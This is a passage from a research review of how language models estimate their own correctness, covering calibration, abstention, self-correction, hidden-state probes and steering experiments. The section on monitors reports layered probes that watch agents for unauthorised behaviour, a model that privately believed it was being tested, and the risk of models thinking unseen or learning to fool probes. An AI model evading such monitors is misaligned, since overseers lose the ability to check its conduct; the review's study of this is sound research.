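The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal difference was 0.16, which suggests that the two are largely unrelated, although Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as approximately inverted. The withdrawal difference had no consistent relation to model size either. On the calibration task, it rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, fell among the Qwen models and stayed flat among the Gemma models. The largest Qwen model was a coding version, so the Qwen models differed in more than size.

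The models failed most clearly on six trick questions about invented categories. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. One would expect this if errors from a shared false inference produce no internal sign of doubt.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the confidence a model states estimates its chance of being right, as people who use these ratings usually assume. In the first phase, each of eight models answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to say "I don't know". One can then compare how well the ratings predict correctness with how well they predict the later decision.

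Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Confidence computed from log-probabilities predicted the two about equally well. In the four models that did not write out reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), log-probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one question set.

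This gap alone does not show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest, and commits only to the first half. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it commits, so the AUROC for that decision is 1. But many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 90% answers are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.70.

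Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings whatever the log-probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit or abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at chance (0.49). This held after further controls for question difficulty. If stated confidence were only a noisy version of the same evidence about correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. So stated confidence contains information that helps predict whether a model will commit to an answer but not whether the answer is correct. This argument depends on log-probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for these four models. It is weaker for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and then give the final answer a probability near 1 even if they wavered earlier.

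The study also shows how many wrong answers models still give when they can abstain. Kumaran tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode) on four sets of questions. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% and abstention from 4% to 46%. Every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. In the combination with 7% accuracy, the model answered at least 54% of the questions, so it gave the user a wrong answer to at least 47% of them all.

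These figures are for models whose developers have since released stronger ones. The newest closed models in Cacioli's battery are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumaran's abstention rates also depend on the prompt, and were lower without a warning to be cautious.

### Rechecking a finished answer

A model that has information about its errors should be able to improve its answers by reviewing them, and early studies reported such improvements. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced several of these gains to flaws in the experiments. Some studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model tried again only when it was wrong. Its accuracy could hardly fall under this procedure, and on multiple-choice questions it would rise even if the model guessed.

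Huang and colleagues removed this help. They asked each model to answer, then to review its answer, and then to answer again in the light of the review. The percentages of right answers fell:

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
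| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | Maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer. When it changed its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct, and that a request to review an answer also pushed them to change it. The larger drops are hard to dispute, but the evidence of harm is weak for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tested. With one wording of the review prompt, its accuracy fell by half a percentage point on each set of 200 questions, a difference of one question per set.

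*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) attributed the earlier failures to biased prompts and random sampling, and reported improvements with neutral prompts and greedy decoding. But Huang and colleagues had already used greedy decoding with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2, telling the models that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and had seen no improvement. The rebuttal covered four models and six sets of questions and gave no error bars.

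Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or extensive training in correction. It also worked on some unusually suitable tasks, such as questions whose answer is a list of items the model can check one by one. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could often repair an answer once they had a reliable account of what was wrong with it. They also warned that if the first attempt gets a poor prompt or fewer tools than the revision, the revision improves the answer for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring.

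A failure to correct an error can mean that the model cannot recognise the error, or that it could but does not react. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and says that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" stands at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui defined the blind spot as

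$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 90.6% of cases when the error is the user's, and in 46.2% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 49%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The test included errors on trivial questions as well as mistakes that language models had made in real mathematical solutions.

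The models therefore had enough knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected. Tsui attributes this failure to their training examples, which are mostly polished answers. In five common training sets for chat assistants, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of written-out reasoning, which do contain corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

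Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, without any training. But every item in the test contains an error, so the result does not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. A model is also expected to reply to a user's message, but not to its own finished sentence. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the statement from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

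The effect was much smaller for errors that models make on their own. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This suggests that for most natural errors, the main obstacle was not that the error appeared in the model's own output, and the model may not have been able to recognise the error at all. The figures fit the objection that a checker with the same weights shares the false beliefs behind the answer.

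*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) emphasises that models without reasoning training can recover from errors that researchers insert into their working. This is compatible with the 64.5% blind spot, because models with a blind spot of that size still correct such errors about a third as often as they correct a user's. Neither result shows whether a model has an internal sign that its own finished answer is wrong, which is the question the experiments on Gemma's hidden states address.

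### Corrections in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning, had a small blind spot in Tsui's test. Some had a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own text more often than in the user's. When the error was in its own reply, DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning phase, reached the right answer in 57% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, did so in 91%. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90%, so most of the difference was in whether the model started a correction at all.

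These corrections happen mainly while the model is still working towards its first answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models that continued to reflect after reaching a candidate answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these later reflections corrected a wrong answer, and the great majority confirmed the existing one. The low percentage is partly due to how often the first answer was right. If 90% of first answers are right, at most 10% of the reflections that follow them can be corrections. But final accuracy also stayed close to first-answer accuracy, so the extra checking achieved little. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

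*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what DeepSeek-R1 wrote after its first answer. Most of the model's checks repeated its earlier reasoning, and they corrected only five failed answers, all of which had only formatting errors. When the researchers cut off the text after a wrong answer and prompted the model to ask what had caused the error and what would follow if a step were different, it corrected some of the failures. But they used this prompt only after failures, so it also implied that something was wrong.

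*FoE* (2026), which traces how errors spread through a chain of reasoning, reports the same contrast between early and late checks. In the first solution, 67.1% of the models' responses to an error were real corrections, and 32.4% changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. In later solutions, such fake corrections and refusals to correct became the main pattern. Even at best, reflection removed only a small share of all errors.

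Greater ability does not necessarily make a model's remaining errors easier to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model did. It proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Put simply, a strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so its remaining errors are on the hard ones. Correction rates on different sets of errors are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at checking itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as limited.

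### Judging the question instead of oneself

A model can pass many of these tests without any information about its own processing. If it declines questions about obscure songs and answers questions about capital cities, its choices will match its accuracy, because most models are more accurate on capitals. Ackerman's controls reduce this problem, but only for the cues they cover. Ackerman also points out that developers may have trained a model to identify the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

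In a stricter test, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had learned from different mixtures of text, and trained each to estimate P(IK). They then compared the estimates on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Question difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, because it would rank the two groups of questions in the same order for both models. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the averages differed by only about 5 to 7 percentage points.

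Kadavath and colleagues then trained each model to predict which questions it would get right and which the other would. For B's record, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's record, both starting points gave 0.863. A similar model trained on the same correctness labels could therefore predict a model's record from the questions alone, with an AUROC less than 0.03 below the model's own.

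## Probes that read correctness from hidden states

When a model doesn't correct a wrong answer, it may have no internal signal of the error, or it may have one that doesn't show up in its text. Behavioural tests struggle to tell these cases apart. Probes can help, because if a probe separates right answers from wrong ones, the hidden states contain information about correctness, though the model may not use it. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that this information is missing, since a different classifier might find it.

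### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers put a large set of questions to a model, mark each answer right or wrong, and save a hidden state from each. A linear probe multiplies every number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is right:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

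A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*, but not the language model itself, until right answers tend to get high probabilities and wrong answers low ones.

The test has to use questions the probe was not trained on. A hidden state in a model of 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 numbers, so a probe with a weight for each can fit accidental patterns in its training answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found that their probes' AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on test data. Limiting how closely the probes could fit the training data cut the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013.

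An early example is Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B and trained a small non-linear network on the hidden states from each of five layers (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025). They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so the probe could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was 71% accurate, compared with 53% when the researchers showed the model five worked examples and asked it whether each statement was true. The statements came from a prepared dataset, so the experiment left open whether hidden states also carry information about the truth of the model's own answers.

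### The choice of layer and token

A model with 32 layers computes 32 hidden states for every token, and a probe may work well on one and poorly on another. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared probes on different hidden states in four Mistral and Llama 3 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered freely, so an answer might read "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the question or of the answer. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford", which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would affect whether the answer is correct.

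The AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct show how much this mattered. Winobias is a set of questions designed to expose gender stereotypes by asking which person a pronoun refers to.

| Source of the score | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
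| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's advantage over the model's token scores was smaller elsewhere. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia, the probe reached 0.83 and the lowest token score reached 0.79. Locating the exact answer also takes an extra step. Orgad and colleagues prompted a language model to extract it from the response.

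Probes usually worked best on the middle and later layers. The signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. At the end of the question, the signal must concern the model's general ability to answer, because no answer exists yet. A probe there gives the same score whether the model then answers "Hartford" or "New Haven". *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) therefore treats detection before the answer and detection after it as separate settings.

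A probe would look better than it is if researchers tried every layer and token and then reported the best result on the test questions. Orgad and colleagues avoided this by using a separate set of answers to choose the layer.

### Transfer from one task to another

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general signal of truth. To allow for a signal that reverses between tasks, they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, which makes values above 0.5 easy to reach. The probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the model's token scores in these tests.

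The exceptions mostly involved tasks that need similar skills: probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, and among tasks that require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness. This resembles the result for P(IK), where training on trivia alone transferred poorly to programming.

Even within factual material, a change of presentation can make probes less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements, then applied them to altered versions of the same statements. It attributes much of the probes' success to superficial resemblance, so a good score on neatly written test statements may not carry over to the text users get.

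### Right answers that the model does not give

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe scored as most likely to be right. This raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, Winobias and maths. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, such as those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states can indicate the correct answer even when the model keeps generating an incorrect one.

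The grouping method explains part of the larger gains. If 27 of 30 samples give the same wrong answer, greedy decoding will usually give it too, so almost any other way of choosing an answer will do better on that question. The rise in overall accuracy is better evidence, because overall accuracy also covers questions the model usually got right, where a poor probe could have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

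The probe also scored each answer after the model had written it, so the hidden states may not have contained the right answer while the model was producing a wrong one. The model could have evaluated the answer only afterward, as a person can recognize a name they could not recall, and the probe's results would have been the same.

Probes detect some kinds of error better than others. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict, from a single answer, how the model's 30 samples would be distributed. These probes identified questions with more than ten different answers at AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions on which the model repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time at only 0.59 to 0.67. We would expect this if hidden states show doubt when the model guesses but mostly not when it holds a false belief. Probes have similar trouble with errors that come from spurious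 associations.

### What a successful probe has found

A probe can use any of the many differences between right and wrong answers that help it predict the labels. As in the behavioural tests, the topic of the question may be enough to predict the labels, without any assessment of the answer.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested a less obvious confound, the model's own verdict on its answer. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers and, when asked whether each is correct, says yes to 45 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A probe that read only this verdict would have an AUROC of 0.85 for correctness, but it would misclassify all 15 answers that the model misjudged.

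Lu therefore concentrated on these disagreements. The study tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong answer where both occurred, and took the hidden state from each answer's last token. Lu separately asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only pairs in which the probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. Among the remaining answers, a probe for truth should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it accepted, while a probe for the model's verdict should do the opposite.

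As a control, Lu built a probe without using the verdicts. Its weights were the average hidden state of right answers minus that of wrong ones. For each of the four models, Lu fitted the probe on maths and tested it on films, and vice versa. In all eight tests, it tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that order. A probe that tracked the truth would have scored below 0.5.

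Lu then tried to separate the two signals. For the verdict, one subtracts the average hidden state of rejected answers from that of accepted ones, first among right answers and then among wrong answers, and averages the two differences. This removes the part that is due to correctness. Swapping the roles of verdict and correctness gives a direction for the truth. On disagreements in the other subject, the AUROCs were:

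| Fitted on → tested on | Verdict direction predicting the verdict | Truth direction predicting the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
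| OLMo-3-7B, maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

Even the direction built to isolate the truth tended to follow the model's verdict. It did little better on new questions from the subject on which Lu had fitted it, where it beat chance in only one of eight cases, Llama on maths. These figures are averages over a fixed range of middle and later layers, so they do not depend on choosing a favourable layer. The verdict direction kept its advantage when Lu adjusted for the length and log-probability of the answers. It also kept it when Lu compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as the explanation.

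Hidden states may still contain information about the truth despite this result, because Lu's directions are simple differences between averages and the study did not test non-linear probes or probes adapted to a task. Orgad and colleagues' probe beat P(True) on trivia by 0.85 to 0.74, which suggests it found more than the verdict the model would state, although a verdict read from hidden states may simply be less noisy than one the model gives when asked. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related problem in models instructed to lie. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied could track the answer the instructions called for, in which case a score below chance did not prove that the truth had disappeared. The paper recommends also training on deceptive examples when labelled ones exist.

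Lu also chose the disagreements deliberately, so the study does not show how common they are in ordinary use. These disagreements matter because a probe that tracks the model's verdict will fail to flag wrong answers that the model would also call correct if asked.

### Reading a whole answer

A linear probe on one token ignores most of what the model computed. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a larger probe that reads the final layer's hidden states for every token of the question and answer. It also reads the attention maps, which record how strongly each token drew on every earlier one in each attention head of each layer. Gnosis first shrinks both inputs to a fixed size, for instance 192 positions for the hidden states, so the computation it needs hardly depends on the answer's length. Two small networks then summarise one input each,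 and a third combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct.

Gnosis has about 5 million parameters, and the language model stays frozen. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate version for each language model on about 14,000 maths problems, each attempted twice, and 40,000 trivia questions. They marked the answers automatically. For the largest model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

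They compared Gnosis with several alternatives, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the same answers and judged them. The AUROCs for two of the models were:

| Model that answered | Judge | Maths contests | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Gnosis | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Gnosis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
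| gpt-oss-20B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Gnosis was not trained on the academic questions and scored lower on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gnosis on two of the three sets for gpt-oss-20B, although Ghasemabadi and Niu describe Gnosis as consistently better than large external judges. The best judges now available are also well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis beat a probe on the final answer token by 0.95 to 0.86 on maths and by 0.87 to 0.71 on trivia. Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that correctness is a property of the whole course of an answer. Orgad and colleagues found the correctness signal concentrated in a few tokens, but their models wrote short answers, while the Qwen models could write up to 12,000 tokens of working. Gnosis also has millions of parameters, compared with a few thousand for the probe, so it may have computed its own assessment of the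 answer from scattered signals. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than the probe's that the model had already computed one.

Gnosis can warn of a likely error before the answer is finished. After reading 40% of an answer, it was already close to its best accuracy on maths and trivia, although it was trained only on complete answers. An operator could use the warning to stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model. But an answer's final length is unknown while the model is still writing, so a working system would have to check repeatedly and set a threshold for stopping. Some of the early signal may also reflect the difficulty of the question, which can be read before the answer begins.

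### Catching invented names and dates

A long answer can mix correct and invented details, and a single score doesn't show which are which. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token while the model writes. They targeted entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries and can be checked with a web search.

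Obeso and colleagues prompted models for detailed answers on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each entity in the answers as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text paraphrased from Wikipedia, the procedure caught 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

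The probe uses the same linear formula, applied to each token at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. Training therefore shifts the emphasis gradually from every token in an entity to the highest-scoring one. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best alternative based on uncertainty, a version of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Small trainable additions to the network's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but they alter the model, so that version no longer reads only what the original model computed.

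Probes are attractive mainly because they are fast. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the text took 4.3 seconds. A model also computes the hidden state before it chooses the token, so in principle a probe can raise an alarm before the user sees anything. Obeso and colleagues demonstrated a system that abstains when the estimated risk of hallucination is high.

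Later work uses more elaborate probes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a non-linear network to capture patterns that a weighted sum would miss. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find the boundaries of an entity, a second to decide whether the model invented it, and two more to grade attempts to correct or retract it. It then uses the grades to train the model. A model trained this way could learn to produce hidden states that score well on the probes without inventing any less, so its developers need to check its facts without relying on those probes.

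Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model could detect invented entities in another model's output. Rathmayr and colleagues built their probe on this idea. An observer model reads source documents, a question and another model's answer, and a linear probe on the observer's hidden states predicts whether the documents support the answer. A single probe worked for six answering models, and leaving one of them out of training lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

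A working probe is therefore not, on its own, evidence of privileged access. In Rathmayr and colleagues' task, the documents and the answer contain everything a reader needs, so an outside model's success is unsurprising. Obeso and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because their probes worked without documents. Still, in Rathmayr and colleagues' task, asking the observer model directly whether the documents supported the answer gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's in each of four models. The observers' hidden states contained information that their replies left out, even when another model had written the answer.

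### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a good AUROC can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a detector flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones, so only about 32% of its flags are correct.

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

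If 20% of the claims were false, 69% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 5% were false but the detector's false-alarm rate were 1%, 83% of its flags would be correct. As models make fewer false claims, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms if its error rates stay the same.

The detector in this example is better than most in the literature. If scores for true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 70% of false claims while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. If 5% of claims were false, about 27% of its flags would be correct.

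The same arithmetic applies to the labels used to train a probe. If 5% of entities were invented, the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for their labelling procedure would mean that about four in five entities labelled as invented were real. Their labels are more reliable than that because they chose prompts that lead models to invent many details. Training on ordinary conversations would not have this advantage.

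Running a second detector on the flagged claims helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 40 of the 45 false claims and about 10 of the 95 true ones, so roughly 81% of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain will be smaller if both detectors follow the model's own verdict, because their mistakes will then overlap.

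### Monitors in use

Probes take little compute, so they suit a first pass over large amounts of text, with slower checks afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind that monitors the company's internal traffic for unauthorised behaviour by agents. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

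A probe finds only what its labels describe. Anthropic has also developed tools that translate hidden states into ordinary language, which could reveal things nobody thought to label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers corroborated this finding by other methods.

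The reward depends on the reconstruction, and nothing in the training directly requires the descriptions to be faithful. The copy that writes them is a language model and can invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models. This is encouraging, but it does not establish whether any particular description is correct.

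Anthropic is interested in monitoring hidden states partly because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states directly.

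## Interventions on the model's confidence signal

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, so researchers also intervene on those states while the model runs.

Patching experiments often start by removing information that the model would normally use. Suppose a model is about to rate its confidence in the answer "Hartford". Researchers replace the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removes the information about what the answer was. They then repeat this altered run, but restore one hidden state, at a single token and layer, to its value in the original run. If the original rating returns, that hidden state carried enough information to produce it.

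Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular hidden state to produce its confidence rating. Researchers keep the prompt the same and replace that one state with an average one. If the rating changes, the model was using the state. If it doesn't, the model may not use the state, or it may have a copy of the information elsewhere.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state *h*. A vector for confidence is usually the average hidden state from high-confidence answers minus the average from low-confidence ones, multiplied by a strength α:

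$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}})$$

A positive α should raise the model's confidence and a negative one should lower it. Strong steering can also create states that never occur in ordinary use, so it gives clearer evidence of what a direction can do than of what it normally does.

Attention blocking traces the route that information takes. Researchers cut the attention link between two tokens and see whether the output changes.

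### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model rates its answer "almost certain", it may have evaluated the answer only when asked for a rating, or it may have evaluated it earlier and retrieved the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with questions from the large trivia dataset TriviaQA. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon.

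Steering the hidden state at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. That hidden state cannot reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later and a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers (30 to 35). Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. The lack of effect there suggests that the rating is not simply a readout of those probabilities.

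Patching gave similar results. Corrupting the answer tokens reduced high confidence ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's hidden state recovered none.

Kumaran and colleagues swapped hidden states at the line break between questions to test whether they carry an evaluation of the answer or just its identity. When a confident answer received the state from a doubtful one, its confidence rating fell, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Both changes were larger than those caused by swaps between answers with similar confidence. Because the donor state came from an unrelated question, the identity of its answer can't easily explain why the rating moved toward the donor's confidence level.

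The route from the line break to the rating is less certain. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the line break to the colon changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control link. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With the longer prompt, cutting the link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the instruction tokens in between could pass the information along.

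In another test with the longer prompt, the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the answer, which changed 70% of ratings. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. The line break carries part of the information, but other tokens also seem to get it directly from the answer, including some that come after the request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant mechanism, though not the only one, but these figures better support calling it an important mechanism.

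The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, restoring the line break's state recovered much of the lost confidence, but ablating it had no effect. Probes detected confidence information throughout the written reasoning, especially near the end, so the model still had other copies to use after the ablation.

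Stated confidence reflects more than the answer's log-probability. Six summaries of the token log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. But this additional information did not make the ratings better than the average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

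In these experiments, the model read its answer as part of the prompt. The stored signal is therefore an evaluation of a question and answer that the model has read. This evaluation requires no memory of having produced the answer, and it does not meet the stricter conditions for introspection.

### Deciding whether to answer

A model could store its confidence and still answer every question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects abstention. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, and then asked the original questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained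 on only 4% of questions.

In the second round, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its first-round confidence predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. It didn't choose especially well, though, since accuracy rose only from 63.7% in the first round to 69.1% on the questions it answered in the second. It gave 637 right answers in the first round and 300 in the second, so probably more than half of its abstentions were on questions it had answered correctly. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

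The researchers then steered Gemma at the last token before its answer, on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, with 59.2% accuracy on the questions Gemma answered. The strongest steering towards high confidence reduced abstention to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the questions it answered.

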